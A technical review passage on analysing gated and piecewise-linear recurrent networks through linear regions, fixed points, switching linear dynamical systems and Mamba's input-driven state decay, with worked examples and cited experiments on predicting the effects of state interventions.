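$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \max(0, z_{t-1}) + b,$$

where $A$ is a diagonal matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose value is positive and a 0 for each of the others. Then $z_t = (A + WD)\,z_{t-1} + b$, which is exactly linear until some unit changes sign. When unit $j$ does, column $j$ of $W$ switches on or off. That can do the job of a gate, and because the ReLU is zero at the boundary, the map has no jump there.

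With $M$ units there are $2^M$ regions, which is too many to inspect one by one. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, therefore gave a ReLU to only $P$ of the units and left the rest linear, which reduces the count to $2^P$. They fitted these networks to time series, let them run freely and compared the results with the data. A few ReLUs were enough to reproduce the overall pattern:

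| Data | ReLUs | Regions used |
|---|---|---|
| Rössler system (simulated chaos) | 1 | 2 |
| Lorenz-63 system (a simple model of convection in the atmosphere) | 2 | 3 |
| Human electrocardiogram | 2 | 3 |
| Human brain activity from functional MRI | 3 | 8 |

For the Rössler and Lorenz systems, the learned piecewise-linear models match the smallest ones that mathematicians had earlier constructed by hand. Their linear regions also seem to be a stable feature of the data. When Brenner and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same system, the possible transitions between regions were identical in all of them, whereas standard PLRNNs divided the same attractor very differently across training runs.

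The small models get the qualitative behaviour right but not the exact shape of the trajectories. For the Rössler system, a network with ten ReLUs reproduced the shape almost perfectly. Such a network has 1,024 possible regions, but it used only 45, and four of those covered 80% of the data. A few linear maps can therefore describe most steps, but the rest need many more. This makes interventions harder to predict, because the system is most nonlinear in the rare regions.

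It is also unclear how far the small counts generalise. Brenner and colleagues caution that some systems may have no such compact description, and that there is no settled way to tell whether a model fitted to real data has found the smallest valid description.

### Almost-linear networks trained on tasks

Reproducing a time series differs from processing an input. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) trained almost-linear networks on tasks and varied the number of ReLUs.

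On IMDB film reviews, a linear network with no ReLUs classified about as well as a network with 100. The linear network had a single slow mode, and 98% of the variance in its state lay along that direction. This fits the earlier finding that a bag of words is hard to beat on IMDB. Training a linear network is a cleaner test than linearising a trained LSTM, because the linear network has been adapted to the task.

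In the addition task, a network reads a stream of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe proved that a linear version of their network can't solve this task. Adding a single ReLU reduced the error by orders of magnitude. In a network with two ReLUs, the state stayed in one region while the inputs were unmarked and switched to another only at the marked ones, so the boundary between the regions worked as a gate. A single linearisation gives a number the same effect whether or not it is marked, so it will be wrong about one of the two cases wherever we compute it.

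One ReLU was also often enough for a network to recall a sequence of eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps, and to apply whichever of two rules an earlier cue had indicated. It was not enough for SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into actions. The best SCAN results, above 99.9% accuracy, required 32 ReLUs among the encoder's 128 units and another 32 in the decoder.

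Brenner and Koppe also tried tanh units in place of ReLUs, and the error on the addition task was about ten times larger. They attribute this to the tanh unit having to approximate the switch by moving between its nearly linear middle and its saturated ends, which is harder to learn. LSTM gates have a similar problem, although unlike these tanh units they can multiply.

The list of which ReLUs are on at each step identifies the network's current linear region. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) points out that tracking this list over time shows how long the network spends in each region and how often it switches. Published counts of LSTM gate saturation don't include the switching rate, which is very easy to compute in these ReLU networks.

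### Fixed points and cycles, region by region

Fixed points are much easier to find here than in an LSTM, where a numerical search returns approximate points and may miss some. Within one region, $z^* = (A + WD)z^* + b$ is a set of linear equations with the solution

$$z^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1} b .$$

If the signs of $z^*$ agree with $D$, $z^*$ is a real fixed point. Otherwise, it lies outside the region whose map produced it, and we call it virtual.

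A one-unit example is $z' = 0.5z - 1.2\max(0,z) + 1$. For positive $z$, the slope is −0.7 and the fixed point is about 0.59, which is positive and therefore real. For negative $z$, the slope is 0.5 and the fixed point is 2, which is not negative and is therefore virtual. A negative state still heads towards 2, so it must cross into the positive region. In one network fitted to brain activity, Brenner and colleagues found that the region the state visited most had a stable virtual fixed point in a neighbouring region. The state kept moving towards that point, crossed the boundary and then spiralled away under the neighbour's unstable map.

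A cycle of $k$ steps works the same way, with a product of $k$ matrices. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives the formulas for a variant with dendritic units, each of which adds up several ReLUs with different thresholds.

Trying every combination would mean solving about $2^{Mk}$ sets of equations. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents a shortcut, an algorithm called SCYFI. It starts with a random combination of regions and solves for the candidate cycle. If the candidate is virtual, the algorithm switches to the regions where the candidate's points lie and solves again. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations it had to try grew roughly linearly with the length of the cycle, though there is no general guarantee that it will be this fast. In a larger network fitted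 to recordings from a rodent neuron, it found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking.

The calculation also gives a minimum number of regions. Each region has a single set of linear equations, so it can contain at most one real fixed point, unless $I - A - WD$ has no inverse. In that case a region can contain a continuous set of them, as in the self-clearing cell below 0.1875. The 10-unit GRU that sorted spoken requests had five stable points and seven saddles. If all twelve are true, isolated fixed points, a piecewise-linear copy needs at least twelve regions to reproduce them, and therefore at least four ReLUs.

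### A fitted model and a given network

Most of these results describe models fitted to the output of some other system, such as a heart or a set of equations, rather than approximations of a particular trained LSTM. If we replace an LSTM's sigmoids with hard sigmoids, we keep its weights and units, so an edit to unit 7 of the original is an edit to unit 7 of the approximation. A fitted model has its own state variables, which need not correspond to the LSTM's.

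The usual tests of fitted models don't show whether they respond correctly to interventions. Brenner and colleagues mainly compared the shape of the attractor and the power spectrum, which is sensible for chaotic systems because even a very good model soon diverges from the exact trajectory. But two models with the same attractor can respond differently when the state is pushed off it, because the data contain little or nothing about states off the attractor. To use a fitted model to predict the effects of edits to an LSTM, we would need to map the LSTM's state to the model's and check that map on edited runs.

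A piecewise-linear description is exact when the trained network is itself piecewise linear. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes a very small example, a ReLU network with ten parameters that takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The network has no constant terms, so its output is exactly linear within each of several wedges that meet at the origin. Its error rate is about 1 in 13,000, and one can work out why from the wedges alone.

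### What happens to a disturbance at a boundary

Suppose we add $\delta$ to the state of a PLRNN. If the disturbed state is in the same region as the undisturbed one, the gap after one step is exactly $(A + WD)\,\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. If both runs later cross the same boundary on the same step, the gap is multiplied by the new region's matrix from then on, and step-by-step linearisation still predicts it exactly.

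It fails when the two runs are in different regions. Let $D'$ describe the disturbed state. Then

$$\delta' = (A + WD)\,\delta + W(D' - D)(z + \delta),$$

and the second term is what the linear prediction leaves out. In the one-unit example, take $z = 0.1$ and $\delta = -0.3$. The linear prediction is $-0.7 \times -0.3 = 0.21$. The true next values are 0.93 without the disturbance and 0.90 with it, so the true change is −0.03 and the prediction has the wrong sign.

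This kind of failure is easy to predict. ReLU unit $j$ changes sign only if $\delta_j$ has the opposite sign to $z_j$ and is larger in magnitude, so $|z_j|$ is the limit on how far we can disturb that unit before the network leaves its current linear region. We have to repeat this check at each later step. With a smooth gate, we can only bound the error.

A push changes where the network ends up only if it moves the state into a different basin of attraction, which is the set of states that lead to a given attractor. Crossing a boundary between linear regions doesn't necessarily do this. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues trace basin boundaries in PLRNNs by starting at a saddle, where the eigenvectors give the local direction of the boundary, and following it backwards in time from one linear region to the next. If the network's map is invertible, as the method assumes, the traced boundary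 can be used to measure how far a state is from the point where a push would send it to a different attractor.

In continuous time there is a further effect. A disturbance can change the moment at which the state reaches a boundary, and for a short while the two runs follow different rules. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, explain the correction for this, which engineers use for systems such as walking robots and power circuits. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the velocities just before and just after the boundary, and let $n^\top$ be a row vector perpendicular to it. If the state itself doesn't jump and the boundary doesn't move, the gap just after both runs have crossed is $\Xi\,\delta$, where

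$$\Xi = I + \frac{(F_2 - F_1)\,n^\top}{n^\top F_1}.$$

The fraction comes from the shift in timing. A disturbance $\delta$ makes the state reach the boundary earlier by $n^\top\delta / n^\top F_1$, and during that time the disturbed run moves at $F_2$ while the undisturbed one still moves at $F_1$. If the state jumps at the boundary, the Jacobian $R$ of the jump replaces $I$, and $RF_1$ replaces $F_1$ in the numerator.

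Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a system that moves at a constant velocity on each side of a boundary. In one dimension, let the speed be 1 before the boundary and 3 after it. A run that is 0.1 ahead crosses 0.1 time units early and spends that time moving at speed 3, so its lead grows to 0.3. The formula gives the same threefold growth, $\Xi = 1 + (3-1)/1 = 3$. The velocity is constant within each side, so both Jacobians are zero, and an analyst who used only them would predict that the lead stays at 0.1.

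ReLU networks in continuous time don't need the correction. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* that the velocity in their networks is continuous across boundaries and only the Jacobian jumps, so $F_1 = F_2$ and $\Xi = I$. Within a region they can write the solution as a sum of exponentials, so the main numerical work is finding when the state reaches the next boundary. The same would be true of a continuous-time network with hard sigmoids, except that its solutions in the sloping regions would not be sums of exponentials.

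The correction matters for gates that are true on-off switches, such as the infinitely steep update gates in the theory of random networks. When such a gate opens, the unit's velocity usually jumps. If the network's state drives the gate, a disturbance shifts the moment of opening and $\Xi$ differs from the identity. If a clock or an external signal drives the gate, the disturbed and undisturbed runs switch at the same moment and no correction is needed.

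The saltation matrix is a first-order approximation for small disturbances, and it assumes that the disturbed and undisturbed runs cross the same boundaries in the same order. It fails when the state only grazes a boundary, because a tiny disturbance can then determine whether the state crosses it. It also fails when the state reaches two boundaries at once, which could plausibly happen in a network where one input can switch many gates together.

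## Switching linear models fitted to recurrent networks

In a ReLU network, the weights determine where one linear map gives way to the next. A switching linear dynamical system is a separate model that learns a small set of linear maps, and a rule for choosing among them, from recorded trajectories. At each step it is in one of $K$ regimes, which we label $s_t$, and the regime selects the linear system that updates the state:

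$$h_t = A^{(s_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(s_t)} x_t + b^{(s_t)} + \text{noise}.$$

In the basic version, a fixed table gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other, so the next regime depends only on the current one and not on the continuous state $h$.

Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, added that influence. With two regimes, the probability that the first one comes next is

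$$P(s_t = 1) = \sigma(R\,h_{t-1} + r),$$

where $R$ and $r$ are learned and can differ for each current regime. This looks just like an LSTM gate without its input term, except that a gate blends two signals and this formula gives the odds of picking one linear system over another. With more regimes, a first sigmoid gives the probability that regime 1 applies, a second gives the probability of regime 2 if regime 1 does not, and so on. The rule therefore divides the state space into $K$ sections with their own linear dynamics, as *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (2018) puts it. The almost-linear networks of the previous section are a relative without the randomness, and *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* rewrites them as a switching system whose regime is the list of active ReLUs.

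### Why the state has to influence the switch

Suppose we add $d$ to the state of a basic switching model. The regimes that follow have the same probabilities as before, so the average change after $k$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^{(s_k)} \cdots A^{(s_1)}\big]\, d .$$

The predicted effect is proportional to the intervention $d$, however many regimes the model has, so the basic version can't predict that a large intervention switches a gate and a small one doesn't. For any particular sequence of regimes, it makes the same kind of prediction as step-by-step linearisation.

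The self-clearing cell from earlier, $c' = \sigma(4-8c)\,c$, shows the difference. We give it two regimes, one that multiplies $c$ by 0.982 and one that multiplies it by 0.018. A basic model might put the cell in the clearing regime on a random tenth of steps. A recurrent model can make the probability of clearing $\sigma(8c-4)$. Starting from $c = 0$, the average predictions are:

| Change in $c$ | Basic switching model | Recurrent switching model | True next value |
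|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

The recurrent model is much more accurate for large changes. But these figures are averages, and for a change of 0.5 no single run of the model is close to the true value. Half of the runs give 0.49 and the other half give 0.01, because the real gate is half open at that point and the model has no half-open regime.

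Linderman and colleagues showed the same thing with simulated data. A point moved around an oval track under four linear systems, and its position determined which one applied. They fitted the basic and recurrent models to 10,000 steps of noisy ten-dimensional observations. The recurrent model recovered the four systems and, when run on its own, generated laps like those in the data. The basic model generated very different paths because it switched systems at random times, regardless of the point's position.

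If a reset token drives the gate, the switch has to depend on the input as well as the state, because the state before the token contains no sign that the token is coming. Linderman and colleagues note that their switching rule can include inputs.

### How the Jacobian switching model works

We could fit a recurrent switching model to the hidden states of a trained LSTM or GRU, but its matrices would be new parameters with no direct connection to the network's weights. Smith and colleagues instead took the matrices from the trained network. They started from the idea that ordinary fixed-point analysis is implicitly a switching linear system, since each fixed point has its own pair of Jacobians, but it has no rule for choosing the right fixed point for the current state.

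Their model, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, has its own state $a_t$, with as many entries as the network's state $h_t$. One step goes as follows.

1. An *expansion network* $E$ takes the model's previous state and returns a point, $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$. It is a small feedforward network with two layers, each as wide as the recurrent network's state.
2. The recurrent network's own Jacobians are computed at that point, with the input set to a reference value $x^*$. This value is usually zero.
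3. The model updates its state with the resulting linear system:

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*).$$

The step contains no noise. It also doesn't require choosing the number of regimes, because $E$ can return any point. It can return eight separate points or a continuous line of them with the same number of parameters.

A true Taylor expansion would begin with $F(e_t, x^*)$ where this equation has $e_t$. The two are equal only if $e_t$ is a fixed point, and otherwise the model makes an error of $F(e_t,x^*) - e_t$ at every step. Training therefore has to push the expansion points towards fixed points, which is the purpose of the third term in the loss:

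$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{switch}} + \lambda_e \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t, x^*) \rVert^2 + \lambda_a \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t \rVert^2 .
$$

The first two terms measure how badly the recurrent network and the switching model each perform the task. The fourth keeps their states close together. Smith and colleagues gave the fixed-point term the largest weight, 100, compared with 10 or 20 for the fourth term and between 1 and 3 for the first two.

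Each training update changes the weights of both the recurrent network and the expansion network, and the switching model has no other parameters. Training can therefore reduce the fourth term either by improving the choice of expansion points or by changing the recurrent network so that linear systems describe it better.

The model keeps the network's coordinates, like the hard-sigmoid copies in the previous section, so an edit to the GRU's state corresponds directly to an edit to $a_t$. By contrast, the oval track that Linderman and colleagues recovered was rotated, because observations alone don't determine the coordinates of a hidden state.

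### Remembering three bits

The first test was a version of the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak used. Three channels each receive −1, 0 or +1 at every step, and the network must output the last nonzero value on each. Smith and colleagues used GRUs with 100 units and trials of 25 steps, and repeated the experiment with ten random initialisations.

They scored held-out trials with the relative error that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used for sentiment networks. They applied the ordinary method to a GRU trained without the switching model. This method again used the nearest fixed point and had to restart from the true state at every step. Its mean error was 0.290, with a standard deviation of 0.021 across initialisations. The switching model ran for the whole trial without restarting and had an error of 0.036 ± 0.004.

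The task is a demanding test of switching because the stored bits change often. The three input values were equally likely, so on each step a given channel had a one in three chance of receiving the opposite of what it stored. At least one of the three bits therefore flipped on about 70% of steps, or 17 to 18 steps per trial. A model that often picked the wrong regime could not have had an average error under 4%.

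At each of the eight memory states, the Jacobians transmit only the inputs that would change the memory. Smith and colleagues checked this by multiplying the leading left eigenvectors of $J$ by the effect of each possible input. The products were essentially zero for inputs that repeat a stored value. A single linearisation can't reproduce this behaviour, because the same input can flip a bit in one state and leave it unchanged in another.

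The input encoding made the task easier for a linear model. Smith and colleagues encoded each channel's input as two numbers, with −1 as (1, 0), 0 as (0, 0) and +1 as (0, 1). Suppose a channel stores −1. Its memory should change by 0, 0 and 2 for inputs of −1, 0 and +1, and no straight line passes through those three points. With two numbers per channel, the model can give the first a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of 2. Smith and colleagues chose this encoding so that the network would not have to respond nonlinearly to its inputs, which is reasonable for studying dynamics. However, the test therefore leaves out the nonlinear response to inputs, which is a large part of how gates behave in ordinary LSTMs and GRUs.

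### Choosing which signal to add up

In the second task, a network received two streams of random numbers, called motion and colour after an experiment with monkeys, and a constant signal that indicated which stream was relevant. The network had to output the running total of that stream. Smith and colleagues used a network with 128 tanh units and no gates.

The network solved the task with two lines of fixed points, one for each context, which never existed at the same time. Along each line, one eigenvalue was 1 and the others were well below it, so the relevant evidence accumulated and everything else faded. The left eigenvector of this slow mode overlapped strongly with the relevant input and hardly at all with the irrelevant one.

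The switching model's error was 0.0091 ± 0.0004 when it ran freely, while the ordinary method's error was 0.385 ± 0.038 even when it was restarted at every step.

The reference input $x^*$ included the context signal for each trial, so the model didn't have to infer the context. The result shows that a linear system is very accurate within each context, and that the two contexts need different linear systems. It doesn't show that the expansion network could handle a change of context mid-trial.

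### One linear system for 108 reaching conditions

For the third test, Smith and colleagues used recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey as it reached through a maze. The recordings covered 2,296 trials of 900 milliseconds each and 108 different reaches. They put their model inside LFADS, an existing method that infers a starting state for each trial and runs a recurrent network from that state to generate the neurons' firing rates. The recurrent network here was a GRU with 100 units.

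The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, although the model could have used a different linear system for every reach, or for every moment of a reach. The expansion points varied slightly but all gave the same linear system, so a single linearisation was enough for this GRU, despite its gates.

Two checks support the result. When LFADS was trained without the switching model, the GRU again had one fixed point and one linear system, so joint training did not create this simplicity. Four of the switching model's five leading planes of rotation were also similar to the first four found by jPCA, which fits rotations directly to the activity, and the frequencies agreed closely. The second check is weaker because jPCA assumes linear dynamics and would find rotations in a more complicated system too.

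This may be partly because the GRU generated each trial from its starting state, without changing inputs that could open and close its gates. The finding suggests that a gated network that runs mostly without input can stay in one regime, but it is weak evidence about a GRU that reads text.

### Whether joint training changes the network

An ordinary GRU solves the three-bit task with stable fixed points at the eight memory states and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRUs had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Smith and colleagues also started joint training from the weights of an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task, and the marginally stable solution replaced the stable fixed points and saddles.

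The 3.6% error was measured on a different network from the 29% error, so comparing them doesn't show how well a switching model would describe the original GRU. The comparison also favours the ordinary method because it could restart at every step, and favours the switching model because training had shaped its GRU to suit it.

The two GRUs can give the same answers on every trial, but this difference can make them respond very differently when someone edits their states. At a stable corner with a largest eigenvalue of 0.8, for example, less than 0.4% of a small change to the state remains after 25 steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.975, 53% remains.

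Larger edits would probably also have different effects in the two networks. In the ordinary network, a saddle lies between two memories, and a push flips the bit only if it moves the state past the saddle. Otherwise, the effect of the push fades. In the jointly trained network, a looser fixed-point search found more marginally stable points between the corners, so a push halfway from one memory to the next might leave the state close to where it landed.

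The change was smaller in the other two experiments. In the context task, networks trained with and without the switching model found essentially the same solution, and LFADS learned a single linear system either way. But networks with similar fixed points can still differ, so the roughly fortyfold drop in error in the context task could reflect better expansion points, a network that stays closer to linear, or both.

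Freezing a trained network's weights and fitting only the expansion network could separate these explanations. It would also let researchers study networks that someone else has trained, whereas the published method trains a new network. Smith and colleagues don't report this experiment.

They see the side effect as potentially useful. If joint training pushes a network towards solutions that switching linear systems describe well, it might make the network more robust or help it generalise, though they say larger studies would have to establish this. Someone who can choose which network to deploy may well prefer a GRU with a 4% error to an equally capable one with a 29% error, but this doesn't help someone who needs to predict what an existing network will do.

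### Where the method should break down

Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to fail only when switching between linearisations around fixed points describes the dynamics poorly. This happens in more cases than one might expect, especially when gates respond to inputs.

In the single GRU unit discussed earlier, the update gate and candidate depend only on the input, so the recurrent Jacobian is $1 - z(x^*)$ at every expansion point. $J$ stays at 0.982 wherever the expansion network places $e_t$. The model is then a single linear system and can't represent a reset token that erases the unit's memory. Smith and colleagues suggest that the expansion network could also take the input, but this wouldn't help here, because the Jacobians would still be evaluated at the reference input. The reference input would have to change from step to step.

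In a full GRU, the update gate usually depends on the state too, so moving the expansion point changes the gate's value. But at a fixed point the slope of the update gate drops out of both Jacobians, as we saw earlier, so the model can include a change in an update gate only by switching to an expansion point where the gate has a different value. It selects that point before using the current input.

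A network can also switch between regimes that have no fixed points of their own. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ReLU networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few hidden states and produce outputs with different probabilities in each. The networks received fresh random noise at every step. Without noise, every run settled at the same point, so the networks did not have a separate stable fixed point for each hidden state.

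With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit. It lingered in one slow region, then moved quickly to another, and the network's output probabilities changed as it crossed. Torre and colleagues note that linearising around the fixed point offers limited insight into this behaviour. A model that switches only between linearisations around fixed points would have just one linear system, because there is only one fixed point.

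They found the switch in six units, which they call kick neurons, in a network trained on a two-state model. Three start the transition in one direction and three in the other. While the network stays in a slow region, the inputs to these units are strongly negative, so their ReLUs are off and have zero slope. A Jacobian computed there predicts that a small change in the state won't affect them, just as it would for a saturated gate. Noise builds up in two larger groups of units until it brings the kick neurons close to their thresholds, and a small further change then turns them on.

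Torre and colleagues tested this account by running the network for 60 steps from the same starting states and with the same noise, with and without a change to the kick neurons. The state stayed trapped in its slow region when they silenced the kick neurons and overshot the other region when they doubled the neurons' activity. Cutting or doubling the noise that reached the kick neurons had similar effects, while the same manipulation of unrelated units left the switching intact.

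This failure is specific to fixed points and does not apply to linear maps in general. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Jacobians computed along the noisy trajectories did help. They had mostly shrinking directions in the slow regions and a few growing ones just before each transition.

### Switching between nonlinear systems

If a linear system is too simple for one regime, we can use more regimes or make each regime nonlinear. Zhang and Saxena (2024), in *Inference of Neural Dynamics Using Switching Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose the second option. Each regime in their model has its own recurrent weights:

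$$h_t = \tanh\!\big(W^{(s_t)} h_{t-1}\big) + \text{noise}.$$

As in the recurrent linear version, the probability of each regime depends on the previous state as well as the previous regime.

They fitted the model to recordings of brain activity in mice and monkeys. In one dataset, a monkey waited, saw a target, received a signal to move, reached, and held its hand in place. The model recovered these five stages from the activity of 180 units more accurately than switching linear models did. It also reconstructed the activity and predicted it 10 to 40 time points ahead with less error, although its advantage in reconstruction shrank as all the models' hidden states got larger.

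This dataset and the one in which Smith and colleagues needed only one linear system come from the same line of monkey reaching experiments, but the results don't necessarily conflict. A recording that includes waiting and holding covers more kinds of behaviour than 900 milliseconds around a reach. Zhang and Saxena chose five regimes partly to match the number of stages in the task. Their evidence for five is reasonable, since 61% of the models with six regimes used only five. Still, the number of regimes in a fitted model depends on the length of the recording and on how much of the activity each regime can describe by itself.

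None of their tests involves an intervention. Forecasting is harder than reconstruction because the model has to continue without seeing the data, but the forecasts cover only behaviour without interventions. Nonlinear regimes also bring back the original difficulty, since predicting the effect of an intervention within one regime again requires either a full simulation or a new Jacobian at each step.

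The same limitation applies to much of the recent work on switching models. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) adds estimates of uncertainty in the dynamics at each location in state space, which would be useful for an intervention that moves the state far from the data the model was fitted to. But its analysis of hypothalamus recordings measures fit by how well the model simulates unperturbed activity. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a review, describes models in which the regime opens and closes communication channels between brain areas, much as a gate would.

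### Tests that pushed the system

The best interventional evidence for recurrent switching linear models comes from mouse brains rather than artificial networks. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) reports that such a model, fitted to neural activity in the hypothalamus of fighting mice, contained an approximate line attractor. The model predicted that activity pushed off the line should quickly return to it, but nobody had yet tested this directly.

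Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, fitted the model to neural recordings from mice that watched other mice fight. The fitted model had one slow direction, along the line attractor, and one fast direction across it. Once the fighting mice were gone, they used light to activate five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the two directions, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

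The effects of pulses to the slow neurons added up, and the activity stayed above its starting level between pulses. The effect of each pulse to the fast neurons faded before the next one arrived. Both results matched the time constants of the fitted model. When Vinograd and colleagues gave the model the same pulses along the slow direction, its state accumulated them in a similar way. Activating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups did not move the activity along either direction.

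The accumulation levelled off after the third pulse. They interpret this as a sign that the line has a limited length, which a linear system could not reproduce. But a slow linear mode that leaks a little also levels off under repeated pulses, so distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the timing with the fitted time constant.

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) describes a stricter numerical test in a related set of neurons. The researchers briefly inhibited the network with light and fitted the model without data from the inhibition or the 20 seconds after it. Simulations with the fitted model then predicted how the activity returned to the line attractor.

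These experiments are good evidence that a model fitted to ordinary activity can predict the response to a push. But they mainly test whether a push near the line fades or persists, which depends on the eigenvalues of a linear system. They don't test whether the model can predict the response to a push that moves the activity into a different regime, which is the case the recurrent link is meant to handle.

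Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated a case where that matters. Their system has two variables, the first of which follows

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.6\,x_1^3 + 2x_1 + 0.1 .$$

This equation has stable points near −1.80 and 1.85 and a border between them near −0.05. If the system rests at −1.80, a push of 1.7 fades completely, but a push of 1.8 moves it permanently to the other stable point, changing $x_1$ by about 3.65. The linearisation at −1.80 predicts that both pushes will fade.

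Tolle and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear model on 40 simulated trials with frequent random interventions, each of which set a variable to a new value, and tested them on 100 new trials. The linear model merged the system's two stable points into one and failed to reproduce trajectories on both sides of the border, even though it was trained with interventions. The nonlinear model recovered both points, but a nonlinear model trained without interventions failed to recover the transitions between them.

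Tolle and colleagues scored the models in three ways, and the differences between them help in judging the other studies in this section. Reconstruction measures how well a model reproduces a recording when given all of it. A model with the wrong dynamics can still do this well, because the data keep correcting it. A rollout tests the model's predictions from only the starting state and the interventions. Latent accuracy measures how closely the model's hidden trajectory matches the true one, which is possible only in simulations. They also applied their nonlinear model to recordings from macaques and humans, where it predicted responses to electrical stimulation that were not in its training data.

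Interventions in the training data also help determine the coordinates of the hidden state. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses recordings without interventions and aims to recover the state up to an affine transformation, so each variable in the model may be a mixture of several real ones. Tolle and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the noise and dynamics, interventions remove this mixing if at least one intervention acts on only one variable of every pair. The model's variables then match the real ones except for their order, scale and zero point.

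Their model is a smooth nonlinear function rather than a set of switching linear systems. A recurrent switching model with two regimes could also represent both stable points, but it would need similar training data, because runs that stay near −1.80 contain almost no information about where the border is. We can easily collect such data from an LSTM or GRU by editing the hidden state as often as we like and recording what happens.

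## Input-dependent selection in Mamba and related models

In an LSTM or GRU, the hidden state helps set the gates, so a large enough edit to the state can move the network into a different regime. A selective state-space model computes its coefficients from the current input and not from the state, so an edit to the state can't have this effect within one layer. The best-known example is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), a language model without attention.

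### The Mamba recurrence

A Mamba layer has many channels, and each channel keeps a small state, usually 16 numbers. We call each of these numbers a mode. At every step the layer uses its current input $x_t$ to compute a step size $\Delta_t$, a write map $B_t$ and a read map $C_t$. If $u_t$ is the channel's own entry of the input, mode $i$ and the channel's output $y$ follow

$$
h_{t,i} = e^{\Delta_t A_i}\, h_{t-1,i} + \Delta_t B_{t,i}\, u_t, \qquad y_t = \sum_i C_{t,i}\, h_{t,i} + D\,u_t .
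$$

The numbers $A_i$ are negative and stay fixed after training, as does $D$, which passes some of the input straight through. The layer then multiplies $y_t$ by an output gate, which also does not depend on the state. A short convolution has already mixed each token with the few before it, so the "current input" covers several tokens.

The step size is $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{a_t})$, where $a_t$ is a linear function of the input. For a mode with $A = -1$, the decay is $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1 - \sigma(a_t)$, which is an ordinary sigmoid gate. Gu and Dao prove that with a single mode, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the recurrence becomes

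$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(a_t).$$

This is the GRU update with a gate and a candidate that depend only on the input. A large step size resets the state and a small one holds it.

The released code differs from this formula. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 weight each write by $\Delta_t$, as in the recurrence above, whereas the theorem's weight is $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$. The two are nearly equal at a step size of 0.02. At a step size of 4, the code's weight is 4 and the theorem's is 0.98, so a reset token in the real model can write much more strongly than a GRU's update gate would allow.

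By the usual cut-offs, many of these gates are saturated before training begins. Gu and Dao start the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 (before the input's contribution) and, by default, start $A_i$ at −1, −2, …, −16. The first mode's decay is therefore between 0.905 and 0.999, and the sixteenth's is between 0.20 and 0.98. One channel can contain both saturated and half-open gates, even though its modes share one step size.

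### Editing the state

Suppose someone adds $d$ to a channel's state and the model then reads the same text as before. The layer's inputs come from the tokens and the layers below, which the edit doesn't touch, so every coefficient is the same in both runs. When we subtract one run from the other, the writes cancel, and after $k$ steps the gap is

$$
\delta_{k,i} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{k} e^{\Delta_t A_i}\Big)\, d_i = \exp\Big(A_i \sum_{t=1}^{k} \Delta_t\Big)\, d_i .
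$$

This is exact for an edit of any size. In an LSTM, the gap would also contain Jacobian terms for the gates that respond to the previous hidden state, and would stop being proportional to $d$ once a gate moved far enough. A single Mamba layer has no such terms, so it can't contain the self-clearing cell described earlier, and step-by-step linearisation makes no error.

All the modes in a channel share the same step sizes, so the total step size since an edit is the only number needed from the text to predict how the edit decays. If the total is 0.5, a mode with $A = -1$ keeps 61% of the edit and a mode with $A = -4$ keeps 14%. Each channel decays like a fixed linear system, except that the amount of time each step represents varies from token to token.

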